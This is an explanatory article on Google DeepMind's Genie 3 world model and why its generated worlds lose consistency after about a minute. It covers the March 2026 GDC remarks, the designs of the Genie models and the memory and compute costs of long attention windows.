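# Genie 3 and the one-minute limit on AI-generated worlds

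## What Genie 3 is and what DeepMind said about it in March 2026

Genie 3 is an AI model from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, that turns a written description into a world a person can move through on a screen. The model generates the world as video, one image at a time, while the person steers. At the Game Developers Conference (GDC) in San Francisco in March 2026, Google said that these worlds start to become inconsistent after about a minute. One of the DeepMind speakers said afterwards that people cannot yet simply make a game with the model. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced Genie 3's successor on 27 October 2026, so both statements describe a model that is no longer the current one.

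### The GDC session

Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other businesses, presented the session on Monday 9 March 2026. The programme entry, GDC's *The Future of Playable Worlds with Google DeepMind* (2026), lists five speakers. Three came from Google Cloud: Ivan Ramirez, its head of customer engineering, and Targoon Siripanichpong and Jamie Pourturk, engineers who work with games companies. The other two came from DeepMind. They were Piermaria Mendolicchio, a research quality lead, and Alexandre Moufarek, whose remarks the press reported. Moufarek is product lead of Inception, a DeepMind team of designers and engineers who work alongside the researchers. His biography from GDC (2026) includes work on *Watch Dogs* and a *Ghost Recon* game at the publisher Ubisoft.

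The room filled up, and the organisers turned away at least 100 people, according to Game Industry Library. Part of the developers' interest went back to January, when Google opened Genie 3 to paying subscribers through a web product called Project Genie, and investors promptly sold shares in games companies, including Unity, Roblox and Take-Two Interactive. In *Engine failure*, the business professor Joost van Dreunen thought the sell-off was premature. Take-Two's chief executive, Strauss Zelnick, separately called it "laughable" that such tools could produce hit games at the push of a button.

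Stephen Totilo of Game File, a newsletter about the games business, reported on the talk and interviewed Moufarek afterward. Most of the later coverage relies on that one report, so several outlets repeating a figure does not independently confirm it.

In the talk, Moufarek said that DeepMind does not aim to replace video games. It hopes the technology will help people "imagine new game experiences" that "you couldn't even imagine without AI" (Game File, quoted in Carcasole, 2026, *We're Not at All in a Stage Where We Can Just Make*). In his later interview with Game File, he made the better-known remark that "we're not at all in a stage" where people can simply use the model to produce a game. He also said that DeepMind is more interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the whole range of tasks people can, and in making digital worlds for AI agents to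 explore. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions. Even so, he thought game developers should "play around" with Project Genie.

Moufarek said that DeepMind isn't trying to replace games and that, as of March 2026, the technology couldn't yet make one. His quoted words do not mention engines, the software on which studios build their games, so "Genie 3 cannot replace game engines" is a paraphrase. In the quoted remarks, he gave no opinion on whether a later model could make a game, and TechSpot understood him to leave that possibility open.

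The one-minute figure came from the presentation. GamesIndustry.biz reported on 11 March that memory limits cause the worlds to show inconsistencies after about a minute, up from only a few seconds months earlier. Ground News' *Google's Genie 3 world models start to break down* (2026) carries the opening of that report. A world is consistent if what it shows now matches what it showed before. For example, a building should stay in the same spot and keep the same number of windows. TechSpot says the scene collapses into "chaotic, hallucinated graphics" after a minute, while GamesIndustry.biz says only that inconsistencies start to appear. The milder wording is probably safer, because it is closer to Game File's original report and describes a gradual process.

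A DeepMind product lead volunteered that the model can't make a game, and this admission is more believable than a comparable boast because it went against the commercial interest of the event. The programme entry offers "living games" that are "profitable to scale" and invites engineers to learn how to automate the generation of environments. However, Google Cloud sells to games studios, so it also benefits from telling them that nobody is trying to take their business.

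The presenters also showed SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent that plays video games. WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation* describes a demonstration in which the agent had to find a spaceship in *No Man's Sky*. Showing SIMA 2 alongside Genie fits what Moufarek said about priorities. DeepMind wants agents that can cope in unfamiliar surroundings, and Genie can generate new surroundings on request for them to practise in.

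### Basic concepts

Genie 3 generates up to 24 still images, or frames, per second. At that rate, a minute in one of its worlds takes 1,440 frames, and the model can start each one only after receiving the user's latest action.

An ordinary video game runs on a game engine, software that stores the game's world as data, updates that data by fixed rules and draws each frame from it. Van Dreunen calls the engine "the foundational codebase that makes up the interactive world". When a player turns away from a tower, the tower's position stays in the data, so the engine can draw the tower again when the player turns back.

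Genie 3 stores no such tower. It is a world model, an AI model that predicts how an environment will look or change next, given its past and an action. World models predate Genie and were not first developed for entertainment. As Bruce, Dennis and colleagues explain in *Genie* (2024), an agent can learn how to behave inside a world model without gathering experience in the real environment, which may be slow, costly or dangerous. They also distinguish world models from ordinary video generators. A video generator produces a clip from a text or an opening image, whereas a world model takes a new instruction at every frame.

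The Genie models use autoregressive generation, which means they produce each new frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest input. They cannot generate the whole video in advance because it depends on what the user does. Suppose a user walks towards a lighthouse and presses the key for "left". From the key press and the recent frames, in which the lighthouse is straight ahead, the model generates a frame in which the lighthouse is a little further to the right. If the user holds the key down, the next prediction starts from that shifted view. Chatbots write in much the same way, with each piece of text depending on the text so far.

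World models rarely process raw pixels, though, just as chatbots don't process raw letters. A single frame at Genie 3's resolution, 720p, has more than 900,000 pixels, most of which resemble their neighbours. Models therefore first compress video or text into pieces called tokens. In text, a token is typically a word or part of one. In the first Genie model, each video token was one of 1,024 possible codes, so the model predicted the next frame as a grid of codes, which another part of the system turned back into a picture.

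The last term, diffusion model, means a model that generates an image or video by removing noise in steps, starting with something like the static on an untuned television and cleaning it up until a scene remains. Genie 2 combines diffusion with autoregressive generation. In *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) call it an "autoregressive latent diffusion model", where "latent" means that the model works on compressed frames. DeepMind's announcement of Genie 3 confirms that the model is autoregressive but does not specify whether it uses diffusion.

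### From Genie 1 to Genie 3

DeepMind published the first Genie in February 2024. It made worlds in the style of two-dimensional platform games, where a character runs and jumps between ledges, and a user could start one from a photograph or a child's sketch. Bruce and colleagues trained it on 30,000 hours of gameplay video from the internet. The videos carried no record of which buttons the players had pressed, so the model learned a set of eight controls from the pictures alone. A new user would not know what each control did, but the effects stayed the same from world to world, and the researchers compare the experience to learning the buttons on a new controller. The model was large, with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and very slow, at about one frame per second. It could use only the last 16 frames, which is 1.6 seconds of play at the 10 frames per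 second of its training videos. Bruce and colleagues named this short memory as an obstacle to keeping a world consistent for long.

Genie 2 followed in December 2024 and moved to three dimensions. From a single image, it generated a scene that a person or an agent could explore with keyboard and mouse, seen through the character's eyes, from behind the character or from above. Parker-Holder and colleagues showed doors that opened, balloons that burst and barrels that exploded, and they reported that the model could correctly redraw parts of a scene that had gone out of view. They also published some failures, including a ghost that appeared in a garden while the player did nothing and a character who did parkour when he should have been snowboarding. The published examples came from the full model. DeepMind also had a distilled version, a faster model that imitates the full one, which people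 could play in real time at lower quality.

DeepMind announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, present it as DeepMind's first world model to allow interaction in real time. That is a little generous, because a distilled version of Genie 2 also ran in real time, though with lower picture quality. Genie 3 generates 720p video from a text prompt and responds to the user's controls as they explore. Users can also type in changes, such as different weather or a new character, which DeepMind calls "promptable world events". DeepMind claims in the announcement that the worlds stay consistent for "a few minutes", longer than the minute that Google gave at GDC.

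The same announcement lists other limitations. Agents could move around a world but had a narrow range of actions, and many of the more dramatic changes had to come from typed events. Simulating several independent characters interacting in one place was still a research problem. Real locations were geographically inexact, and writing on signs was often illegible unless the prompt specified the text. Most of these limitations would trouble a game designer even in a world that always stayed consistent, which makes them relevant to Moufarek's statement seven months later. At first, only a small group of academics and creators had access.

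### Project Genie

Google widened access on 29 January 2026 with Project Genie, an experimental web product that lets subscribers use the Genie models. At launch it was open to adults in the United States with a subscription to Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive consumer plan, which cost $250 a month. PC Gamer found it odd to call something an "experimental research prototype" while charging that much for it. Google said other countries would follow but gave no dates.

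A user describes a place and a character with text or an uploaded picture. Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, then produces a preview, which the user can adjust before entering the world. The user also chooses a first-person or third-person view and a way to travel, such as walking, riding, flying or driving. Genie 3 generates the path ahead as the user moves, and the user can download a video of the trip afterwards. Users can also choose a ready-made world from a gallery and alter its prompt to produce a variation. The product is closer to a toy or a sketchbook than to a development tool. The launch post, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), describes no way to set a goal, keep score or write a rule.

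Rivas and colleagues warned that worlds might not follow the prompt or the laws of physics closely, and that characters could be slow to respond to the controls. The product launched without the promptable events announced in August. Each generation stopped after 60 seconds, though Starling Lab (2026) noted that users could re-enter a world afterwards.

That cut-off is a session limit, the longest time a product lets a user stay in one generated world, whatever the model could do. The minute that Google talked about at GDC is how long a world lasts before inconsistencies begin. In March 2026 the two were about the same length, so an ordinary subscriber's session ended at about the time the inconsistencies were due to start, and the subscriber had little chance to see them. On 18 November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced that the newer model was open to AI Ultra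 subscribers. Google raised the session limit for Genie 3 to three minutes at the same time, according to overfeed.news' *Google DeepMind releases Genie 4 world model to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

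## How a world is generated frame by frame

A session in Project Genie starts from one picture. The model generates the rest autoregressively, one frame at a time, and each new frame becomes part of the input for the next.

### One step of generation

The opening picture can come from several places. In Google's *Ask a Techspert* interview with Shlomi Fruchter and Jack Parker-Holder, who co-lead the Genie project, Parker-Holder recommends using an image plus some text. For example, the image can be a photograph of a dog on a beach, and the text can add that the sea is choppy. In May 2026 Google added Street View pictures of real places in the United States as starting points.

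The step that follows has a compact notation:

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ, c)

Here x is a frame and t is its number, so x₁ is the first frame, xₜ is the frame now on the screen and xₜ₊₁ is the frame the model is about to make. The action aₜ is what the user does while looking at xₜ, which may be a key press or nothing at all. The condition c is usually the text that describes the world. The vertical bar means "given" and p is a probability, so the whole expression is the probability of each possible next frame, given every frame so far, every action so far and the condition.

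The survey *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) defines the step in almost the same way, except that the condition c can change from one step to the next. This allows for Genie 3's promptable events. If a user types "it starts to rain" at frame 500, c includes the rain from then on.

Because p is a probability, the model samples each frame from many acceptable continuations. The opening picture of a house doesn't settle what is behind it, so one user who walks round the house may find a garden and another may find a car park. Once the model has generated the garden, it is part of the past, and later frames should agree with it. Mistakes also become input to later frames, just as correct details do.

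Ordinary video generation is easier because the model computes p(x₁, …, x_T | c), the probability of all T frames together, and can adjust the middle of a clip to suit the end. Genie can't do this because it generates each frame before the later ones exist. "It's more of a language model than a classic video model," Parker-Holder said in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. The two kinds of video model are similar enough that researchers can convert one into the other. *minWM* (2026) presents an open-source method for gradually retraining a finished video generator to use only earlier frames, follow camera movements and produce each frame quickly.

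Speed is a large part of the difficulty. At 24 frames per second, the model has about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame. Sending the user's key press over the network to a cluster of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and sending the frame back adds further lag.

The formula has no term for the world's state. In the standard theory that Liu and colleagues describe, a world has a state s, meaning everything that is true in it, and a viewer observes only part of that state. The state changes according to its own rule, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). A game engine stores s in its data, but Genie has only frames, actions and text, and must recover anything else about the world from them. Fruchter told Google that the model simulates everything "with no game engine running in the background".

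### The three parts of Genie 1

DeepMind has published a full design only for the first Genie model. That model has three parts: a video tokenizer that compresses frames, a latent action model that works out the controls, and a dynamics model that predicts what comes next. All three are transformers, the type of neural network that chatbots also use.

The tokenizer has 200 million parameters. It divides a frame of 160 by 90 pixels into patches four pixels wide and replaces each patch with one of its 1,024 codes, giving about 920 codes per frame. Identifying one of 1,024 codes takes ten bits, so the frame shrinks to roughly a fortieth of its raw size.

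Each code also carries some information from earlier frames, which improved the results. Bruce and colleagues compared tokenizers by Fréchet Video Distance, which measures how much generated videos differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. A tokenizer that compressed each frame on its own scored 114.5, while Genie's scored 81.4. In Genie's tokenizer, a patch exchanges information only with other patches in its own frame and with the same position in earlier frames. A design in which every patch could draw on every patch of every frame scored 272.7, perhaps because it fitted its training clips too closely.

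The latent action model is the cleverest part of the design. Parker-Holder recalled in a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds* that the big challenge was where the actions would come from, because the videos had no record of which buttons were pressed.

DeepMind's solution was to have the model learn its own labels for the actions. During training, an encoder receives the frames up to some moment and the next one, and chooses one of eight codes to represent the change. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the next frame using only the earlier frames and the code. Training adjusts both together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

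Eight codes amount to three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. The decoder can already predict most of the next frame from the earlier ones, since the background, the ledges and the character's clothes rarely change, but it can't predict what the player chose to do. The best use of the three bits is therefore to record that choice, so one code comes to mean "moved left" and another "jumped" without anyone defining them.

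The method doesn't guarantee that the codes will match a player's buttons, so Bruce and colleagues tested whether they do. They applied the same code five times in a row from several different opening pictures, and found codes that consistently meant left, right, jump and do nothing. They also ran a harder test in CoinRun, a simple platform game that was almost certainly not in the model's training data. They used the latent action model to label videos of an expert playing, and trained an agent to imitate those labels. The agent still needed labelled examples to translate the eight codes into real buttons, but with as few as 200 it solved as many levels as an agent trained on the expert's true button presses.

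The latent action model has 300 million parameters and works from raw pixels rather than the tokenizer's codes. Bruce and colleagues compared how much control each input gave. They generated clips with the actions inferred from a real video and again with random actions, then measured how much further the random version departed from the real frames. The gap was 1.91 decibels with pixels and 1.33 with the tokenizer's codes, so compression had probably discarded some information about movement. When a person plays, the system keeps only the latent action model's list of eight action codes, and the player picks one by number, from 0 to 7.

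That number goes to the dynamics model, which carries out the step in the formula and has 10.1 billion of the total 10.7 billion parameters. In training, it receives the actions and video codes, with at least half of the codes blanked out at random, and learns to predict the missing ones. During play, it starts with the next frame entirely blank and fills it in over 25 passes. The tokenizer's decoder then converts the completed grid into a picture. Running such a large network 25 times per frame helps explain why Genie 1 generated only about one frame per second.

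In terms of the formula, each x is a grid of codes and each a is one of eight numbers. There is no c, because the opening image is the only prompt. The history is shorter than the formula suggests, because the model can use at most 16 frames.

To build the training data, Bruce and colleagues searched video titles for words related to platform games and collected 55 million 16-second clips, about 244,000 hours in total. Many clips were poor, with menu screens or streamers' faces in the way. The team spent about ten hours rating 10,000 videos by hand, trained a small classifier on the ratings, and used it to discard almost nine-tenths of the collection. A test model trained on the remaining 6.8 million clips had a Fréchet Video Distance of 54.8, better than the 61.4 of a same-sized model trained on all the clips. The team then trained the full dynamics model on 256 TPUs.

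The method works outside games too. A separate model with 2.5 billion parameters, trained on videos of robot arms, again without any record of the commands, learned consistent controls for moving the arm up, down and left. It also learned how a bag of crisps deforms when the arm grips it.

### What DeepMind has disclosed about Genie 2 and Genie 3

According to DeepMind's brief description of Genie 2, an autoencoder compresses each frame, as the tokenizer did in Genie 1. A large transformer then predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier ones and the user's action. In training, a "causal mask" hides later frames, so the model learns to predict each frame only from what came before it.

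The main change is that Genie 2 fills in the new compressed frame by diffusion instead of choosing codes for a blank grid. *Astra* (2025), which openly describes a different world model, shows how diffusion fits the formula. At every stage of noise removal, Astra's network receives the earlier video, the actions up to the present and the text prompt. Genie 2 works on the same principle, but it generates a single frame at a time, while Astra generates a short chunk of video.

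Genie 2 also uses classifier-free guidance to make its controls more effective, according to Parker-Holder and colleagues. A model using this technique makes one prediction with the action and another without it, then exaggerates the difference. If pressing "left" would shift the view slightly, guidance makes the shift more pronounced.

Parker-Holder later told a16z speedrun that Genie 2 was a bet that autoregressive generation could scale. He said its training data combined 2D and 3D environments. DeepMind hasn't disclosed the size of the model or dataset, or how Genie 2 learned to respond to a keyboard and mouse. The team may have had videos with recorded key presses, or it may have learned latent actions again and then matched them to keys.

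DeepMind has disclosed even less about the design of Genie 3. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say little more than that the model has to take account of a history that grows with every frame. DeepMind has disclosed more about results, such as the 720p resolution and the typed events. The original announcement gives a speed of 24 frames per second, and Google DeepMind's product page, *Create your own worlds*, gives 20 to 24.

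Genie 3 is probably a diffusion model, like Genie 2, though DeepMind has not confirmed this. According to Parker-Holder, the Genie team teamed up with Fruchter, who had co-led Veo 2, Google's video generator, and had worked on GameNGen, a model that simulated the game *Doom* in real time. Both of those are diffusion models too.

DeepMind has not disclosed Genie 3's parameter count or training data, how many past frames it can use at once, or how it compresses them. It also hasn't said how key presses and typed events enter the model, or how many chips one user occupies. Outsiders therefore can't trace a particular failure in a Genie 3 world to a particular part of the system. To explain why its worlds deteriorate, they have to rely on DeepMind's general remarks, on Genie 1 and on other models whose designers have published more.

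Little of this has changed with Genie 4. Google DeepMind's product page for Genie 4 says that Gemini models now help keep the simulation coherent, but it gives no architecture, size or training data either. In one robotics demonstration, a Gemini model writes a plan for a task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions (c in the notation above) while the simulation is running.

### Worlds stored as 3D scenes

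Other systems generate a world by building a three-dimensional scene first and drawing pictures of it afterwards. They differ in what they store.

Video games usually represent objects as meshes, which are surfaces made of small triangles with known positions. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, instead represents a scene with a neural network and has no list of objects or surfaces. In *NeRF*, Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) trained the network on photographs of a single scene. The network takes five numbers, three for a point in space and two for the direction of view, and returns a colour and a density, which is roughly how solid the scene is at that point. To draw a picture, the software follows a line from the camera through each pixel, queries the network at points along the line and blends the results.

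The density at a point doesn't depend on where the viewer is standing. The review *NeRF* (2022) explains that the designers imposed this restriction so that different views of a scene would agree. A wall therefore stays in place when seen from the other side, but its colour can vary with the angle, which allows for shine and reflections.

Gaussian splatting stores a scene as a cloud of tiny, semi-transparent ellipsoids, each with a position and a colour. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023) introduced the method, which rendered scenes reconstructed from photographs at 30 or more frames per second in 1080p, a higher resolution than Genie 3's. A scene can contain millions of ellipsoids, according to *Dream machine* (2026), and some products can export the scene as a mesh.

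*Dream machine* uses the term "world model" for systems that generate 3D scenes, and contrasts them with video, which is flat and can't be walked around in. Genie fits neither category, because it produces flat frames and stores no scene, yet still lets the user walk around. It does this by generating each frame in response to the user's movement.

DeepMind's Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that NeRFs and Gaussian splatting depend on an explicit 3D representation, whereas Genie 3's worlds are "far more dynamic and rich" because the model creates them frame by frame. A basic NeRF, for example, does not include time among its five inputs, so the network returns the same output at every moment, and a river in the scene stands still unless someone adds a mechanism to make it flow. A model trained on video needs no such addition, because water flows in videos, and the most probable next frame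 of a river shows the water a little further along.

DeepMind's claim holds up fairly well against older 3D systems. Liu and colleagues cite WonderWorld, which lets a user travel through a generated scene that is otherwise frozen. But they also describe newer systems, such as VerseCrafter, that give individual objects their own paths through a 3D scene, so the gap is narrower than DeepMind's wording suggests. DeepMind offers no measurement for the comparison. Genie 3 also had trouble with movement. In August 2025, the month of the announcement, Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun that more dynamic scenes generally worked less well because their motion tended to die down.

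Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie 3's consistency "an emergent capability", meaning that it came out of training and no part of the system enforces it. DeepMind therefore gives up a built-in guarantee that different views of a world will agree.

### Where the red door goes

One of DeepMind's demonstrations of Genie 2 began with a picture of two houses in a forest, one with a red door and one with a blue door. Suppose a player in a similar scene sees only the red door, then turns left until it slides off the right edge of the screen. Where the door is after that depends on the system.

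| System | What it stores | Where the red door is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mesh | Triangles with positions and colours | In the list of triangles, at the same coordinates as before |
| Gaussian splatting | Ellipsoids with positions and colours | In a cluster of red ellipsoids, at the same coordinates as before |
| NeRF | A trained network | Spread through the network, which still returns "solid and red" for points on the door |
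| Genie | Past frames, past actions and the text | In the frames that showed it, and in the text if the text mentions it |

When the player turns back, the three systems with a stored scene draw the door from the new camera position. They don't need a record of whether it has been viewed before.

Genie stores no coordinates for a door, so it has to predict the door's position from earlier frames and the player's key presses. Suppose the player turns left for one second, with a red door visible in frames 1 to 24, then looks at the trees for four seconds, up to frame 120, and then holds down the key for "right". The earlier frames show the door's color, its handle and a crack in its paint, and the key presses show how long the player has turned in each direction. From these, a well-trained model will give a high probability to frames in which the door comes back into view from the right-hand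 edge.

This works only if the model can still use the frames that show the door. Genie 1 could not have done it, because it kept only 16 frames and would have lost the last one showing the door 1.6 seconds after the door left the screen. It would then have filled the space with something that suited the trees, possibly another door. DeepMind says Genie 3's visual memory lasts up to a minute, so the door should still be there after a four-second look at the forest. The memory is limited partly because a longer history takes more computing.

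The prompt can still help a little after the earlier frames are gone. If it mentions a house with a red door, the model is more likely to draw one. But the prompt won't specify how far along the wall the door was or where the paint had cracked, so those details may be different when the player returns.

A further difference appears if the player leaves the door swinging. A game engine can keep moving the door while the player looks at the trees, and have it closed by the time the player turns back. Liu and colleagues observe that in most video world models, the world changes only where the user is looking. No frame between 25 and 120 shows the door, so the model has not simulated its swing and has to pick a plausible position for it when the player turns back. LiveWorld, one of the newer systems in their survey, tries to correct this by continuing to simulate the parts of the world that are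 out of sight.

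## Why the model forgets what it showed a minute ago

At GDC, Google blamed Genie 3's one-minute limit on memory, according to WN Hub. The press reports don't make clear whether this means visual memory, which is how far back the model can recall what a place looked like after it has left the view, or the physical memory of the chips that run the model. The distinction may not matter much, because the model can recall a place only by using data about the frames that showed it, and those data take up a lot of the chips' memory.

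### How attention finds an earlier view

Transformers, the type of network behind Genie 1 and Genie 2, consult the past through a mechanism called attention. From each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like a label on a file, and the value like the contents of the file. To draw one patch of a new frame, the network compares that patch's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and blends their values according to how well they match:

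wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Here q is the query of the new patch, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of earlier token i. The product q·kᵢ is large when the two lists match, d is the length of the lists, and dividing by the total makes the weights wᵢ add up to 1. Suppose a user turns back towards the red door, and for one new patch the scores q·kᵢ/√d are 4 for an earlier patch of the door, 1 for the wall beside it and 0 for a tree. The door then gets about 94% of the weight, so the new patch comes out red. A real model repeats this in dozens of layers and over many thousands of tokens. Training adjusts the network until its queries match useful keys, so no programmer writes a rule for matching views.

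The keys and values of a finished frame don't change, so the system computes them once and stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. The context window, the stretch of past frames and inputs that a model can consult, is in practice the part of the history whose keys and values are still available.

Researchers can observe this in open models. In *WorldKV*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered two world models along a short route and recorded which earlier frames received the most attention. The camera turned right, stopped, turned left, stopped near its starting direction and turned right again. During the left turn, attention rose on frames from the opening part of the route, which had shown the same scenery. When the camera stopped near its starting direction, attention settled on the first frame. During the last right turn, it moved to the frames from the left turn. In each case the models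 drew on the frames that overlapped with the current view, even when more recent ones were available.

A second experiment by the same group shows that the length of the window can determine whether a model remembers a place. Matrix-Game-2.0, an open world model with 1.3 billion parameters, learned from short clips and normally uses only its last six compressed frames. With that setting, it failed to redraw places it had left. When Yi and colleagues gave it access to everything it had generated so far, without further training, it reproduced the earlier views. The model could therefore already use old frames that its normal settings excluded.

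DeepMind hasn't confirmed that Genie 3 uses attention in this way, but it describes the model doing much the same thing. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that when a user comes back to a place last seen a minute ago, the model needs to draw on what it generated then. In their example of a walk around a Greek temple, the trees to the left of the building look the same at 0, 20 and 40 seconds, although they leave the view in between. DeepMind says the model can also recall changes from a user's specific interactions for up to a minute.

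### What happens when the frames are gone

With a window of W frames, the formula from the previous section becomes:

p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ₋W₊₁, …, xₜ, aₜ₋W₊₁, …, aₜ, c)

The model now predicts the next frame from the last W frames, the last W actions and the text. Older frames and actions affect the prediction only through traces they left in those W frames.

In the earlier example, the red door was on screen in frames 1 to 24, and the player looked at the trees until frame 120 before turning back. With a five-second window (120 frames), the model can use at least one frame showing the door until it has generated frame 144. A player who turns back at frame 121 will therefore probably find the door where it was. If the player looks at the trees for one more second, every frame showing the door will have left the window, and the model will have to generate a plausible replacement.

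The model computes a probable next frame in the same way whether the relevant history is present or missing, so no blank patch or error message marks the replacement as an invention. The actions drop out of the window together with the frames, so the model also loses the record of how far the player has turned.

Earlier systems with short memories failed in the same way. Oasis, a playable imitation of *Minecraft* that the companies Decart and Etched released in 2024, generated each frame from the one before. The programmer Simon Willison noted in December of that year that a player who looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground came back to a new world, because a frame full of sky contains almost no information about the hills below it. GameNGen, the model that simulated *Doom*, had a related problem. According to heise online, it forgot within a few seconds where enemies were once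 they had left the view, and how much ammunition the player had.

The one-minute memory limit applies to each place separately, counting from the last frame that showed it. If the player glances at a door every thirty seconds, the model keeps generating new frames of it, which can serve as the reference for the next glance. This probably explains how DeepMind can describe worlds as largely consistent for several minutes while giving the visual memory as one minute. But each new frame of the door is based on earlier generated frames, so small errors can build up even though the door never drops out of the model's memory.

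### A minute of video in tokens and gigabytes

The obvious remedy would be a longer window. DeepMind hasn't published Genie's figures, so the following example uses another model's numbers to show what that would require. *Wan* (2025), a technical report from a team at Alibaba, describes an open video generator in enough detail for this. Wan shrinks each frame eightfold in height and in width, merges every four frames into one compressed frame (a "latent frame"), and cuts the result into patches of two by two. According to Wan-AI's *Wan2.1-VACE-1.3B* (2025), the smaller version of the network has 30 layers, each working with lists of 1,536 numbers.

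The table applies those figures to one minute of video at Genie 3's resolution and speed. It is an illustration, not an estimate of Genie 3's memory.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shrink a 1280 × 720 frame | 1280 ÷ 8 by 720 ÷ 8 | a grid of 160 × 90 |
| Cut it into 2 × 2 patches | 80 × 45 | 3,600 tokens |
| Merge every four of the 24 frames in a second | 6 × 3,600 | 21,600 tokens per second |
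| Keep one minute | 60 × 21,600 | about 1.3 million tokens |
| Store the key and value of one token in every layer | 2 × 30 × 1,536 numbers × 2 bytes | about 184 kB |
| Store the whole minute | 1.3 million × 184 kB | about 240 GB |

The uncompressed pixels of the same minute would take only about 4 GB. The cache is about sixty times larger because every layer of the network keeps its own keys and values for every token. A system could store just the pictures and recompute the keys and values when it needs them, but that would be too slow for a world generated in real time.

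Wan generates clips of about five seconds, so it never has to store a minute of history. The table therefore describes a hypothetical network of Wan's size, converted to generate video step by step. It also uses the small version at 720p, although Wan-AI recommends that version for 480p and warns of less stable results at 720p. The larger version, which is meant for both resolutions, has 40 layers of width 5,120. At that size, each token takes about 819 kB and a minute takes slightly more than a terabyte.

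Genie 3's true figure could be much higher or lower than 240 GB. It responds to a new action at every frame, so it may not merge frames in groups of four. Without merging, the total for the small network would be about 960 GB. But DeepMind may use much stronger compression than Alibaba does, or a design in which fewer layers keep a long history, and either would lower the figure.

Measurements on other models suggest that the order of magnitude is realistic. *Quant VideoGen* (2026), by researchers at Berkeley, MIT, Nvidia and elsewhere, uses the same formula for cache size and reports that five seconds of 480p video from the open model LongCat-Video need about 34 GB, compared with 27 GB for the model's parameters. At that rate, a minute would need around 400 GB. Yi and colleagues measured LingBot-World-Fast, an open world model with 14 billion parameters. Three latent frames took up about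 3.4 GB, and a minute took more than 200 GB, which exceeds the memory of a single B200, one of Nvidia's large data-centre chips. The model has only 1,560 tokens per frame, fewer than half the number in the table.

Storage on this scale is expensive, but a company with Google's resources could spread it over several chips. Using the stored history is harder, because the model has to do it while a person waits for the next frame.

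### The real-time deadline

Genie 3 produces a frame about every 42 milliseconds. At that pace, a model that merges frames in groups of four, as in the illustration, has about 167 milliseconds for each group. Merging gives it no extra time per frame, and it makes the controls less responsive, because a key press that arrives just after the model starts a group can't affect the picture until the next group.

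Within those 167 milliseconds, the illustrative model would have to compare 3,600 new queries with 1.3 million stored keys, or about 4.7 billion comparisons in each layer and 140 billion across all thirty. A diffusion model repeats these comparisons at every step of noise removal. A film studio can render a difficult frame overnight, but a late frame in an interactive world makes the picture stutter.

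Doubling both a film's length and the model's memory takes more computation than doubling the length alone. Suppose a one-minute film contains 360 latent frames. If the model compares each frame with a window of 20, counting the frame itself, the minute requires about 7,000 comparisons. A two-minute film requires about 14,200, or roughly twice as many. If the model instead compares each frame with itself and every earlier frame, the first frame requires one comparison, the second requires two, and so on up to 360, for a total of 360 × 361 / 2, or about 65,000. Two minutes then require about 260,000 comparisons, four times as many, because the memory has doubled along with the film.

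The storage only doubles, from 240 GB to 480 GB. *Wan* describes the same pattern for training, where the computing needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, while memory use and the rest of the computing grow in proportion to it. Attention is a modest share of the total for short clips, but it can take up to 95% of the training time at a million tokens, slightly fewer than in the illustrative minute. Wan's attention runs over the whole clip at once, both forwards and backwards in time, so the percentage wouldn't be exactly the same for a model like Genie.

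In a live world, the user notices the time taken to generate the latest frame more than the total, and that time increases as the session goes on. Yi and colleagues ran LingBot-World-Fast with its full history on four B200 chips. The model started at 8.87 frames per second and slowed to 3.61 by the end of a minute. At the slower speed, a frame takes 277 milliseconds, between six and seven times as long as Genie 3 has for each frame.

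*PackCache* (2026) reports a much steeper rise in the time per frame for Lumos-1, a different kind of autoregressive model, on a weaker chip. The later frames of a clip only 24 frames long took more than 160 seconds each. That setup is far from what a product would use, but it shows how quickly a growing history can slow a system that does nothing to limit the computation required.

### What the usual economies lose

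The simplest way to limit storage and computation is a sliding window, which keeps the most recent frames and discards the oldest each time a new one arrives. Storage and time per frame then stay constant however long the session runs. Windows in open models are short. *Quant VideoGen* lists a default of 21 latent frames, or about five seconds of video, for a version of Wan converted with a method called Self-Forcing and running at Wan's usual 16 frames per second. HY-WorldPlay, a world model from Tencent's Hunyuan project, keeps 20 frames. In the illustration above, a full minute would need 360.

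A sliding window also discards frames by age alone. *Light Interaction* (2026) observes that autoregressive video models typically use a fixed window regardless of the camera's path. If a user stands still in front of a wall for five seconds, a five-second window fills with nearly identical pictures of the wall, and the model loses the frames that showed the street behind the user.

Many systems therefore keep the first few frames permanently and let the window slide over the rest. Engineers call these permanent frames the attention sink. The opening picture sets the style, the lighting and often the main character, so keeping it helps the world look consistent, but it doesn't help the model remember places the user discovers later. InSpatio-World, for example, lets users move through a scene from an existing video. Yi and colleagues explain that it keeps the input video in the permanent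 part of its window and so remembers that scene, but it has no way to preserve the new scenery it generates beyond the original video.

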